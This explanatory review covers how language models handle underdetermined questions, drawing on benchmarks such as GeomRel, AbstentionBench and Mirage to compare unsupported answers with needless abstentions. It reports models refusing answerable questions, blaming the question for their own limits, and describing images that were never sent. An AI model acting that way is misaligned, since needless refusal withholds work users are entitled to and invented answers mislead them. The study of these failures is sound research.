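# How large language models handle underdetermined problems

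## What makes a problem underdetermined, and the two ways to get it wrong

An underdetermined problem gives too little information to fix one answer. The term comes from algebra, where a system with fewer equations than unknowns usually has many solutions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and who asks how much to give. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has not mentioned. Large language models often receive questions like this, and they can make two opposite mistakes. A model may name a dose without being given the weight, or it may ask for more information when it already has enough to answer.

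### Completions

If x + y = 10, and x and y can be any numbers, then x could be 3 (with y = 7) or 12 (with y = −2). Each pair of values is a completion, which is a way of filling in the missing facts that is consistent with everything given. The question "What is x?" is underdetermined because different completions give different values of x.

If we ask for 2x + 2y instead, the three completions give 6 + 14, 8 + 12 and 24 − 4. The sum is always 20, because 2x + 2y is twice x + y. This question is determinable, meaning it has the same answer under every completion, even though x and y remain unknown.

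In general, let C be the set of completions and f(c) the answer under completion c. The question is determinable if f(c) takes exactly one value across C, and underdetermined if it takes several. If C is empty, the givens contradict each other, as they would if someone added x + y = 12 to the equation above. *MathDebugger* (2025) has an example of each defect: a rectangle with sides in the ratio 2:1, whose area can't be determined, and a 10 by 5 metre rectangle with a supposed perimeter of 50.

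Whether a problem has a fixed answer depends on the givens, the question, and the values allowed. If all we know is that x + y = 10, we can't find x, but we can tell that xy is not greater than 25, because xy = 25 − (x − 5)². The question "Is x less than 10?" has no fixed answer if x can be any number. If x and y must be positive whole numbers, the answer is yes, because x can only be from 1 to 9. A test author who leaves such a restriction unstated can easily mislabel an item.

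Researchers have defined underdetermined problems in several ways. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, describe a problem by its variables, their permitted values, the constraints between them, the values already known and a target. They call a problem underspecified, meaning underdetermined, if the target's value does not follow from the rest. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) adds a degree, the smallest number of further values needed to determine the target. If the target is x in x + y = 10, the degree is one, because learning y is enough. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, call a question answerable when its context supports exactly one answer. This definition groups underdetermined problems with contradictory ones, which support no answer. The grouping is convenient for scoring,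 but the two kinds of problem need different replies, because the asker has to add a fact to fix an underdetermined problem and withdraw one to fix a contradictory problem.

Proving a question underdetermined takes less work than proving it determinable. Two completions that disagree are enough, as *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) points out, so x = 3 and x = 4 suffice. A proof that 2x + 2y is fixed has to cover every completion. In *ClinDet-Bench*, a test built on medical scoring rules, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) similarly say that one must consider every possibility for the missing facts, including unlikely ones, and check that the conclusion holds for all of them.

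Database theory has an older version of the same idea. A null in a table marks a missing value, and a "certain" answer to a query is one that is correct whatever values the nulls stand for. *A Formalization of SQL with Nulls* (2020) cites a finding that SQL, the standard query language, makes both kinds of error, returning answers that are not certain and missing some that are.

### Ignorance, ambiguity and false premises

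A model can also fail to answer a question because it lacks the ability, even when the answer is fixed, as with the ten-thousandth prime number. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, call this "model uncertainty" and use "data uncertainty" for questions without a unique objective answer. The right next step differs, since a calculator or a search can help with the prime, but only the asker can help with x. The 18 models they tested often confused the two kinds of uncertainty. The most extreme case was Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba. On mathematics questions, its ordinary version scored 84.8 out of 100 at recognising its own limits, while the version trained to reason at length scored 0, though both solved the problems with nearly the same accuracy. Ren and colleagues suggest that such training leads the model to expect a solution, so it attributes its own failures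 to a flaw in the question.

Ambiguous wording is also distinct from underspecification. "What is twice x plus y?" can mean 2x + y or 2(x + y). Li and colleagues place ambiguity at the stage of turning words into a formal problem, and underspecification at the stage of solving it. A question can have both problems. Given only that x + y = 10, this one has a single answer, 20, under the second reading but not under the first.

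The asker can also add a premise. If x + y = 10, "Why is 2x + 2y equal to 30?" has a false premise, and the right reply is to correct it. "Given that y = 4, what is x?" is harder to classify, because x + y = 10 neither supports y = 4 nor rules it out. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added invented premises like this to school arithmetic problems. One problem asked for a total in dollars but gave no prices. When told that Jones was born in Ohio, a model replied that the total could not be determined. When told that Jones sold each item for $3, the same model multiplied by 14 and answered $42. Across four fairly small models, the share of problems flagged as unanswerable was 8 to 30 percentage points lower when the invented premise was usable. As Madiraju concedes, $42 is a fair answer if the asker may stipulate a price, but it is a worse one if the price came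 from a faulty search result.

### The two errors and how to count them

Abstention means declining to commit to an answer, for example by saying that information is missing. Suppose a test has ten underdetermined questions, such as the value of x, and ten determinable ones, such as the value of 2x + 2y. The counts below are invented.

| | Model gives a definite answer | Model says "cannot be determined" |
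|---|---|---|
| **Underdetermined (10)** | Unsupported answer: 4 | Correct abstention: 6 |
| **Determinable (10)** | Right to answer: 8 | Needless abstention: 2 |

The table records only whether the model should have answered. Some of the eight answers in the lower left may still be wrong because of ordinary mistakes in the working.

Unsupported answers can do obvious damage. In a benefits-eligibility test reported in *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared applicants ineligible in 94 of 139 cases that lacked critical facts, although none of those cases contained a disqualifying fact. Needless abstention attracts less notice. In an example from *Knowing What's Missing* (Jain and Garimella, 2025), a model was given a passage about a scheme that lets local authorities keep part of the business rates they collect. When asked for the scheme's purpose, the model called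 the passage insufficient, although the passage gave the purpose without calling it that.

If a test has ten underdetermined and ten determinable questions, a model might answer "cannot be determined" to eight of them and be right about six. Precision is the share of those verdicts that are right, in this case 6 out of 8, or 75%. Recall is the share of underdetermined questions that receive the verdict, in this case 6 out of 10, or 60%. A model that answered "cannot be determined" to everything would have 100% recall but 50% precision, because only half the questions are underdetermined. On a test made only of underdetermined questions, its precision would also be 100%, so it would get the highest possible score without reading the questions.

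A model that always abstains can score well even on a test that mixes answerable and underdetermined questions. Many studies report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.67 both for this model and for the one in the table. The harmonic mean of the success rates on the two groups of questions does separate them. The model in the table gets 69% (from 60% and 80%), while the one that always abstains gets zero (from 100% and 0%). *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar harmonic mean to judge the balance between answering and abstaining. Precision also depends on the share of underdetermined questions in the test. If 10 questions in 100 were underdetermined, always abstaining would have a precision of only 10%, which is why Ren and colleagues adjust their counts for the sizes of the groups.

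Models sometimes learn to refuse every problem. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, gave models full reward for a correct answer and partial reward for abstaining, and found that standard training methods could produce a model that always abstained. Wording alone can cause milder shifts. When Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, told models that they could declare a mathematics problem unsolvable, correct abstentions rose sharply, but models specially adapted to French or Greek also abstained needlessly more often in that language. A test with only unsolvable problems would have missed the needless abstentions.

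### Building the test items

Most tests remove information from a solvable problem. Madiraju traces this practice to SQuAD 2.0, a 2018 reading-comprehension test that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues remove all the text before the final question. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) deletes only one condition, chosen at random, from a word problem with two or three numerical conditions. *VCSearch* (2024) keeps the sentence but replaces its number with a vague word. The type of alteration affects the result. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) compares six types over 274 problems, and no model tested did well on all six.

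Removing a given from a problem does not always make it underdetermined. If the givens are x + y = 10 and 2x + 2y = 20, removing either one loses no information. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, looked for this redundancy in 53 translation puzzles from a British linguistics competition, where the solver works out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. In 7 of the puzzles, every question stayed answerable no matter which single example was removed. Their criterion is rough because it counts a question as unanswerable if the only example of a word it needs is removed, but a clever solver might work out that word from related forms. Some of the other 46 puzzles may therefore also remain solvable after an example is removed.

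Even when a fact is missing from the prompt, a model may still have learned it in training. Jain and Garimella gave GPT-4o questions from two standard collections without the accompanying passages, and it answered more than half correctly. They removed the questions it had answered correctly before testing whether models could tell a sufficient passage from an insufficient one.

Other methods avoid some of these problems. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) replaces the needed sentence with an irrelevant one of the same length, so that the length of the text doesn't reveal that something is missing. For questions about pictures, Hasanov and colleagues swap in a different image or ask about an object that is not there. They also delete the correct choice from the list of options, which makes a question unanswerable in a different sense. If the options for 2x +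 2y are 18, 22 and 24, the answer is still 20, so the correct response is "none of these" rather than "cannot be determined".

The most reliable labels come from a formal model. Li and colleagues generate logic and planning problems from explicit variables and constraints, so a program can check which missing value would determine the target. These problems are artificial, though, and labels are harder to settle in natural language. One of Jain and Garimella's passages reports that Metallica's earnings rose to $43.1 million in 2004 thanks to a tour. They label this sufficient to state what the tour earned, but a strict reader would object that the figure covers the whole year. The flawed problems in *Soohak* (2026), a test of research-level mathematics, are the least artificial, because contributors submitted them by accident.

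### Why each item needs a solvable twin

However an item is altered, it needs to be paired with one that differs only in the deciding fact. Otherwise a model can score well by using surface cues such as length, topic or clumsy editing. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) cites a similar problem in a related field, where a classifier taking tests of textual inference recovered the right label without seeing the text it was supposed to reason from. *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) scores such pairs by "dual accuracy", which credits a model only when it solves the normal item and also withholds an answer on the unsolvable one. A model that refuses every item or answers every item therefore scores zero.

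Testing a model on a complete problem and a copy with a fact removed doesn't show whether it can tell which missing facts matter. Suppose the complete problem gives x + y = 10 and x − y = 4 and asks for x, which is 7, and the copy omits the second equation. A model that abstains whenever something seems to be missing will handle both versions correctly. A third item, which also omits the second equation but asks for 2x + 2y, exposes this model because the answer is still 20. ClinDet-Bench includes all three conditions, but Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, who created it, later found a flaw. In *When to Stop Asking* (2026), they note that they had made the incomplete cases by removing more and more facts, so the determinable cases tended to contain more information. A model could do well by judging how much information a case seemed to contain. Their newer test pairs a determinable case with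 an undeterminable one that lacks the same number of facts.

### Scoring the replies

The simplest way to score a reply is to include abstaining as a fixed option. ClinDet-Bench, for example, offers "Met", "Not met" and "Unable to determine". This makes scoring exact, but the option is also a hint that abstaining may be right, and its effect is hard to predict. When Miyai and colleagues added "None of the above" to items whose correct choice had been deleted, the dual accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 rose from 0.6% to 38.8%, while that of the larger LLaVA-Next-34B fell from 53.2% to 29.9%. Both models are now outdated.

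Free replies are closer to ordinary use, but a person or a program has to read them. Madiraju searched the replies for set phrases such as "cannot be determined". A check of 40 replies found a gap in the rule for spotting definite answers, and rescoring showed that the rule had missed 21.3% of the items with a usable premise and 4.0% of the others. Most recent studies use a second language model as judge. The judge in *AbstentionBench* agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, which leaves roughly one verdict in eight wrong, enough to hide a small difference between two models.

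A judge also needs a rule for replies that both answer and abstain, such as "There is no single value of x, but if the two numbers are equal, x is 5." Kirichenko and colleagues count caveats and partial answers as abstention. *Soohak* gives no credit for a refusal that does not address what is mathematically wrong with the problem, so a bare "I don't know" would pass the first test but fail the second.

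## Geometric figures described in words: the GeomRel test

A description of a geometric figure nearly always leaves something out. "ABCD is a convex quadrilateral" doesn't specify the side lengths or the angles. It is enough to show that A, B and C are not on one line, because the figure would otherwise be a triangle, but not enough to show whether AB is parallel to CD. A model has to work out whether the missing facts matter for each question.

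Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Geometric Structures?*, built a test of this kind, called GeomRel. They worried that models reach correct answers by luck. On 50 problems from an older collection, Geometry3K, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the right final answer 36% of the time but identified the geometric relations correctly only 12% of the time. GeomRel therefore leaves out the calculation and asks only for the relation. The nine models they tested date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are not a guide to current models.

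### Building the questions

The questions are multiple choice and cover 26 relations between points, lines, angles and shapes, such as whether two lines are parallel or whether a point is inside a polygon. They are given as text without diagrams, and all the figures are flat. The basic set has 333 questions, each built on a single definition or property. The advanced set has 2,296, many of which chain two or three facts. One example describes a parallelogram ABCD, a triangle ABE and an irrelevant point F, the midpoint of BE. Line AB meets line BE at B, and CD is parallel to AB, so line CD must also meet line BE.

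Every question includes the option "Cannot be inferred". To create questions for which this is the right answer, Wang and colleagues removed a condition or replaced it with an irrelevant one. In their example, lines AB and CD are both perpendicular to line EF, which makes them parallel to each other. They then make CD perpendicular to some other line, GH, instead. If GH happens to be parallel to EF, AB and CD are still parallel. If GH is perpendicular to EF, then AB and CD are perpendicular too. Two completions disagree, so the question is underdetermined. (Even the original version relies on the figure being flat, because in three dimensions two lines perpendicular to a third can point in different directions.)

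Combining facts accidentally made some advanced questions ambiguous, and the team kept these with "Cannot be inferred" as the answer. Underdetermined questions make up 27.94% of the basic set and 26.49% of the advanced set.

The team also added copies of questions with relabelled points or irrelevant details, which enlarged the collection by a quarter. Relabelling doesn't change the geometry, but in a trial on about 300 questions it raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on basic line questions and lowered it on advanced ones.

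### Errors per 100 underdetermined questions

GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, had the highest average accuracy, at 77.86% on the basic set and 47.93% on the advanced set. Random guessing would score about 28% on either set. Accuracy counts the two errors together with ordinary mistakes, but we can estimate each error separately from the precision and recall that Wang and colleagues report for "Cannot be inferred".

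Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.56 on the advanced set. For every 100 underdetermined questions, it correctly abstained on 56 and gave unsupported answers to the other 44. Those 56 were 39% of all its abstentions, so it abstained about 144 times in total, about 88 of them on determinable questions. The advanced set has about 277 determinable questions for every 100 underdetermined ones, so Claude 3 Opus called roughly 32% of the determinable figures undecidable.

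The table gives the same conversion for all nine models. The counts are approximate because the published scores have only two decimal places.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Unsupported answers per 100 underdetermined questions | Needless abstentions on the accompanying 277 determinable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-110B | 0.30 | 0.68 | 32 | 159 (57%) |
| QwenMax | 0.32 | 0.60 | 40 | 128 (46%) |
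| Claude 3 Opus | 0.39 | 0.56 | 44 | 88 (32%) |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.43 | 0.50 | 50 | 66 (24%) |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.48 | 52 | 64 (23%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.43 | 0.14 | 86 | 19 (7%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.45 | 0.14 | 86 | 17 (6%) |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.32 | 0.05 | 95 | 11 (4%) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.63 | 0.16 | 84 | 9 (3%) |

This conversion assumes the standard definition of precision. The paper's wording is garbled. It describes precision as the share of truly unidentifiable cases "among those that the model failed to identify", which probably means the cases in which the model answered "Cannot be inferred". Under the standard definition, the scores of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, imply that it abstained on 0.14 × 26.49 ÷ 0.45, or about 8.2%, of the advanced questions. The paper separately gives this share as 8.21%, which supports this reading.

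No model did well at telling the two kinds of question apart. Qwen1.5-110B, from Alibaba, abstained on 68% of the underdetermined questions but also on 57% of the determinable ones. Llama 2 13B abstained on 5% and 4% respectively, so its abstentions had almost nothing to do with whether the question had an answer. The gap between the two rates was widest for GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, at about 25 percentage points each. Claude 3 Opus was about as good as the two GPT-4 models at spotting underdetermined figures, but it abstained more often on both kinds of question.

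The F1 scores obscure much of this. Always answering "Cannot be inferred" would score 0.42 on the advanced set. Both Qwen models scored exactly 0.42, and the best models scored only 0.46.

More than half of GPT-4-Turbo's and GPT-4o's abstentions on the advanced set were needless. Wang and colleagues take the balance between the two models' precision and recall as a sign that they do not abstain hastily. But precision equals recall whenever a model abstains as many times as there are underdetermined questions, even if it abstains on the wrong ones.

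The stronger models did much better on the basic set. GPT-4o gave unsupported answers to 20 of every 100 underdetermined questions. It abstained needlessly on 8% of determinable questions, or about 21 times per 100 underdetermined questions. On the advanced set it made each error more than twice as often. Claude 3 Opus went from 13 unsupported answers per 100 underdetermined questions on the basic set to 44 on the advanced set, and from needless abstention on 18% of determinable questions to 32%. The models probably lost track of what the longer descriptions implied, and so couldn't tell whether the facts determined an answer. If they had only become more cautious on harder questions, unsupported answers would have fallen as needless abstentions rose.

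### What the mistakes look like

The paper prints four answers from QwenMax, Alibaba's commercial model, to illustrate the two errors. In one question, the only information given is that quadrilateral ABEF is a trapezoid, and the model must determine how lines AB and EF are related. A trapezoid has a pair of parallel sides, which here could be AB and EF or BE and FA. QwenMax listed two possibilities (though it misnamed the second pair), then answered that AB and EF must be parallel because the question mentioned them. This is an unsupported answer, because mentioning those lines does not rule out the other possibility.

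The example of the opposite error is less convincing. Lines AB and CD have equal slopes, and the question is how AB is related to a third line, EF. QwenMax replied that AB and CD were parallel, but that it could not infer the relation because it knew nothing about EF. The paper marks this as wrong. As printed, however, the question gives no information about EF, so the reply is right. Perhaps the question was meant to be about CD. The captions of this example and the trapezoid example also appear to be swapped, since the trapezoid carries the label for an answer with no definite conclusion.

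A third example has a pentagon ABCDE with AB = 5 and again asks about line EF. QwenMax abstained, correctly, because the location of F is unknown. (The fourth example, about a hexagon, has a problem of its own, discussed below.)

GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers elsewhere in the paper include clearer cases of needless abstention. Told that A, B, C and D are the vertices of a convex quadrilateral, the model said it could not determine whether A, B and C were on one line without more information. In a longer question, side BC of triangle ABC is extended past C to a point D, and the diagonals AD and GF of a trapezoid AGDF cross at E. The model had to say whether E is inside the triangle. The diagonals must cross somewhere between A and D, and that segment is outside the triangle, so the answer is "Outside" whatever the trapezoid's size and shape. GPT-3.5-Turbo correctly put E on line AD, but then stopped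 and chose "Cannot be inferred".

In one reply, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote that it could not determine how two angles were related, but then selected "None of the above", which means that the relation is known but isn't on the list. Counting abstentions by the selected letter would miss this one.

### Doubtful answer keys

Some of the errors in the table may come from flaws in the test rather than from the models. In one question, HNFO is a rectangle, and side HO is extended to a point B. Triangle OMB has a right angle at O, and E is the foot of the altitude from M to OB. The altitude is therefore the side MO, so E is the same point as O, a corner of the rectangle. The only options are "Inside", "Outside" and "Cannot be inferred", and the answer key lists "Outside". The hexagon question has the same construction, and the foot of the altitude is again a corner, but the paper marks "Inside" as correct.

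Another question describes a quadrilateral ABCD and a point E, with AE perpendicular to BC and DE perpendicular to AD. These conditions don't guarantee that angles BED and AED are supplementary (add up to 180°), which is the answer in the key. Suppose E is on side BC, with B and D on opposite sides of line AE. Angle BED is then 90° plus angle AED. If angle AED is 45°, the two add up to 180°, but if it is 60°, they add up to 210°. The question is underdetermined, so a model would be right to abstain, but the scoring would count the abstention as needless.

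Other questions are contradictory. One describes a regular pentagon BFCGE whose diagonals BC and FG cross at E. The diagonals of a regular pentagon cross inside it, so they can't cross at a corner. A second question has the same error, with the diagonals of a pentagon NAYLD crossing at D. No figure fits either description, yet the answer key gives a definite answer to the first question and "Cannot be inferred" to the second. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered "Cannot be inferred" to the first and was marked wrong. The same letter was probably used for two different points when the descriptions were put together.

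These are only printed examples, so we can't tell how common such flaws are in the full set. The human scores are another reason for caution. Five graduate students in science and engineering averaged 71.74% on the basic set and only 47.79% on the advanced set, about the same as GPT-4o. On advanced questions about lines, they scored 39.34%, well below GPT-4o's 52.91%. The students may have lost patience with long descriptions full of arbitrary letters, or the answer keys may be wrong. The paper doesn't report precision or recall for the students, so we can't tell how often a careful person would make each kind of error on these questions.

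### Why did some models abstain more?

Wang and colleagues suggest that Claude 3 Opus and the Qwen models abstained so often because their developers took measures against hallucination (making things up). This is plausible, but they did not test it. A test would need to compare versions of the same model with and without those measures, because models from different companies also differ in other aspects of their training.

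They also describe the Llama models as having high precision and low recall, and interpret this as a tendency to force an answer. Their results show the low recall but not the high precision. On the basic set, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B had the lowest precision of the nine models, at 0.30 and 0.43. Since 28% of the basic questions are underdetermined, a model that abstained at random would have had a precision of about 0.28, almost as high as the 8B model's.

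Llama 2 13B had a precision of 0.67 on the basic set, but that may be based on just three abstentions. The reported share of underdetermined questions, 27.94%, matches 19 out of 68, and 68 is about a fifth of the basic set. If Llama 2 13B was tested on only 68 questions, 19 of them underdetermined, two correct abstentions out of three would produce both its precision of 0.67 and its recall of 0.11.

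One experiment in the paper does compare versions of the same model. The team trained Llama 3 8B further on GeomRel questions and their answers, using 60% of the questions for training and holding back 20% for the final test. They did this with both the chat version and the base version, which is the model before its developers train it to follow instructions. The results on the advanced set were very different:

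| Llama 3 8B | Share of "Cannot be inferred" answers |
|---|---|
| Chat version before the extra training | 8.21% |
| Chat version after | 67.40% |
| Base version after | 21.41% |
| Correct share | 26.49% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that instruction training had left the chat version with a bias towards caution. This is hard to reconcile with their description of Llama models as too ready to answer, and with the first row, where the same chat version abstained less than a third as often as it should have. A simpler possibility is that the extra training went badly. "Cannot be inferred" is the only option that appears in every question, so a model that learned little else could choose it by default. Chat training also doesn't always have this effect, since both the chat and base versions of Qwen2-7B, a small Alibaba model, did well after the same extra training.

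The base version of Llama 3 8B reached 62.75% accuracy on the advanced set, well above GPT-4o. This shows that even a small model can learn to answer GeomRel questions and abstain about as often as it should. The model may not have learned much geometry, though. The questions follow a limited number of patterns, and some are copies of others with new letters. If copies of the same question appeared in both the training and test data, the model could have recognised them.

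### Can a better prompt help?

The paper also proposes a two-stage prompting method called GeoCoT (Geometry Chain-of-Thought). In the first stage, the model lists everything that follows from the description, without trying to answer the question. Given a rectangle ABCD, for example, it would write that AB equals CD and that AB is perpendicular to BC. In the second stage, the model receives this list together with the question and picks out the relevant facts. It then assumes that a particular relation holds and works backwards to check whether the assumption fits those facts.

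The researchers tested GeoCoT only on GPT-3.5-Turbo. With a few worked examples in the prompt, accuracy was 72.55% on the basic set and 51.98% on the advanced set. The reported gains of 9.15 and 14.79 percentage points are relative to a prompt whose examples gave answers without reasoning. Compared with examples that included ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the gains were about 5.4 and 9.5 points. Without examples, GeoCoT beat the plain prompt by only about 4 points on the advanced set.

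The paper reports only accuracy, so it is unclear whether GeoCoT reduced unsupported answers, needless abstentions or just ordinary mistakes. The first stage ought to help with needless abstention. In the convex quadrilateral question, a model that began by listing the figure's properties would probably have written down that no three corners are in line. On 24 questions that the team checked, GeoCoT increased the share of necessary intermediate facts that appeared in the model's reasoning, with a rise from 57.14% to 68.35% on advanced questions.

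The second stage could reduce unsupported answers, but only if the model tests more than one relation. In the trapezoid question, the model can assume either that AB and EF are parallel or that they meet without reaching a contradiction, so the right answer is "Cannot be inferred". A model that stopped after assuming they are parallel would answer "Parallel".

A printed GeoCoT answer contains a related mistake. The question is whether corner B of quadrilateral ABCD is on line AF, where F is a point on the diagonal AC. The correct answer is no, because AF is the same line as AC, which doesn't pass through B. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered "No", but it reasoned that nothing given placed B on the line, "so there is a contradiction". Missing information doesn't contradict anything, and the same reasoning would produce a confident "No" to an underdetermined question.

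### Later models

Nobody appears to have published the precision and recall for the answer "Cannot be inferred" on GeomRel for models released in 2025 or 2026. The closest thing to a retest is Abe, Han and Miyao (2026), *多次元幾何学的推論における大規模言語モデルの性能評価* ("Evaluating large language models on multidimensional geometric reasoning"). They adapted GeomRel's line questions, kept the "Cannot be inferred" option and added versions in three and four dimensions. The newest model they tested was o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. On the three types of two-dimensional multiple-choice question, o1 had accuracies of 86.11%, 99.44% and 94.93%, while GPT-4o had 80.56%, 84.44% and 85.51%.

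The first two of those types use the same figures and differ only in the answer options. When asked whether two lines intersected, o1 was almost always right, but it was wrong on about one in seven questions about whether they were parallel, perpendicular or neither. Abe and colleagues report only accuracy, so some of these mistakes could be unsupported answers, some needless abstentions, and some neither.

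Models have become much better at geometry in general. On *GeoGramBench* (2025), a test of reasoning about figures specified by program code, GPT-4o scored 21.40%, o1 scored 70.92% and GPT-5 scored 75.01%. Current models would therefore probably make far fewer mistakes on GeomRel, particularly where older models failed to follow a chain of facts. We don't know how the remaining errors would divide between the two kinds, but models from late 2025 still made both on medical scoring rules.

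## When the picture itself is missing or unreadable

GeomRel's questions describe each figure in words, but many other questions depend on an attached picture, which sometimes fails to arrive. Such a question is underdetermined if different pictures that fit the text would lead to different answers. Two studies of this situation reached seemingly opposite results. In one, models almost always declined to answer without the picture, while in the other they usually described a picture that nobody had sent.

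### School mathematics without the figure

In *Seeing Is Solving*, Croteau and Heffernan tested models on problems for pupils aged about 11 to 14 from Illustrative Mathematics, an American curriculum. They selected 376 problems that can't be solved without the figure. In one of them, Kiran bends wire around an 8 by 10 inch rectangle to make a picture frame, and the pupil must find the perimeter of the wire. The figure shows that the wire forms a row of rounded bumps, which makes the answer 62.8 inches.

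Six models attempted each problem three times with the figure and three times with the text alone. Two of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o and xAI's Grok 2 Vision, date from 2024 and are now outdated. The other four came out in 2025. Croteau and Heffernan gave the models a reply format with a field for whether the problem was solvable. They instructed the models to mark a problem as unsolvable if information was missing, and to list what they needed. They counted a reply as an abstention only if it marked the problem as unsolvable in that field.

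Without the figure, the models abstained in 95.4% to 98.9% of attempts. On the picture frame problem, Grok 4 asked for the figure or a description of the wire's path, but in one attempt o3 added up the sides of the rectangle and answered 36 inches.

The models gave a few correct answers even without the figure. All 101 came from 14 problems, on which the models were right 40% of the time. Croteau and Heffernan list what a solver would have to assume for each problem, for example that the face of a cube is divided into a 3 by 3 grid. The models probably guessed the most familiar arrangement, but the text allows others, so these answers are still unsupported.

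With the figure present, every problem should have had an answer, so any verdict of "unsolvable" was a needless abstention.

| Model | Unsupported answers without the figure | Needless abstentions with the figure | Wrong answers with the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1.2% | 31.6% | 27.8% |
| o3 | 2.4% | 19.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.3% | 15.6% | 41.7% |
| GPT-4o | 3.2% | 13.3% | 49.0% |
| o4-mini | 3.9% | 10.7% | 31.6% |
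| Grok 2 Vision | 4.6% | 6.7% | 58.9% |

All six models abstained needlessly more often than they gave unsupported answers. Models that made fewer errors of one kind made more of the other, apart from a tiny reversal between o3 and GPT-4.1. This suggests that the models differed in how readily they abstained. Grok 2 Vision had the fewest needless abstentions, but it was no better at reading figures, since it answered wrongly in more than half of its attempts with the figure.

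Some needless abstentions probably came from figures that the model couldn't read. On 15 problems, at least one ordinary model succeeded but the three reasoning models (Grok 4, o3 and o4-mini) never did. Croteau and Heffernan examined one failed reply to each problem from a reasoning model, and found that eight called the problem unsolvable and seven misread the figure. The reply format had no separate way to report an unreadable figure, so the models may have used "unsolvable" for this too. That would be the same confusion Ren and colleagues found between a model's own limits and a flaw in the question.

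A few of the abstentions may have been right. A second person checked 70 of the problems labelled as needing their figure and judged six of them unsolvable even with the figure.

The test also leaves out problems that can be solved without the missing figure. Croteau and Heffernan removed six of these after reviewing problems that at least one model had solved from the text alone. One asks by what percentage a solid's volume grows when its height doubles, and the answer is 100% whatever the shape of the base. Without such problems, the test can't detect a model that abstains whenever a figure is missing. The review also would have missed any problem that was solvable from the text but that every model declined, so it would have stayed in the test and the models would have received credit for abstaining.

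### Describing pictures that nobody sent

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) put together 200 questions about pictures and sent them to models without any picture. The questions cover 20 categories, from X-rays to licence plates. One asks what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". The team tested leading models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and added no instructions about reply format or missing information.

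On average, the models confidently described the missing picture more than 60% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call such a description a "mirage". With no image provided, GPT-5 reported clear lungs on a chest X-ray, and Gemini 3 Pro counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle. When the team added a common instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data", most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time.

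The scoring was rough. GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned a missing picture or expressed uncertainty, and every other reply counted as a mirage. A refusal on privacy grounds would therefore count as a mirage, but a reply that hedged and then described a picture anyway would not. The 200 questions also had no versions with pictures, so the experiment could not measure how often models abstain needlessly when a picture is present.

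The team also ran six established tests of image and video understanding with the images and videos removed. Four models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. This result is weak evidence about their willingness to abstain, because the prompts for five tests included the instruction "You MUST select exactly one answer", and the sixth required a reply of one to three words.

### OpenAI's test with the images deleted

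The two studies used different models, but that can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. *Introducing GPT-5* reports that o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time. In Croteau and Heffernan's study, the same model declined 97.6% of the time. The questions, prompts or scoring must therefore account for much of the difference.

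For GPT-5 with reasoning, the figure was 9%. According to the system card, a technical document published with the model, OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on requests with important content removed, including questions about missing images, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do the task. The test therefore resembled the training. On *AbstentionBench*, which covers many other kinds of unanswerable question, recall rose only from 0.44 for o3 to 0.53 for GPT-5. OpenAI does not report how often either model abstained when the chart was present.

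The improvement didn't fully carry over to a later model. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 was more likely than earlier models to invent answers when images were missing. It attributes part of the increase to prompts with strict requirements such as "Only output an integer". Following that instruction leaves no way to report that the image is missing, and GPT-5.2 gave priority to the format.

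### Why the results differ

The prompt probably explains much of the disagreement. Croteau and Heffernan told their models how to report missing information. Asadi and colleagues did not, and their added instruction implied that there was visual evidence to use. Neither team varied the prompt in a way that tests this explanation, but Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) did in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. Their questions came with a blank or wrong picture rather than no picture. The model gave unsupported answers to 44.7% of these questions with the ordinary prompt, 89.9% when told to answer directly, and 7.0% when given an instruction about abstaining. The abstention instruction also raised needless abstention on the correct pictures from 1.6% to 38.0%. Croteau and Heffernan likewise found few unsupported answers and many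 needless abstentions.

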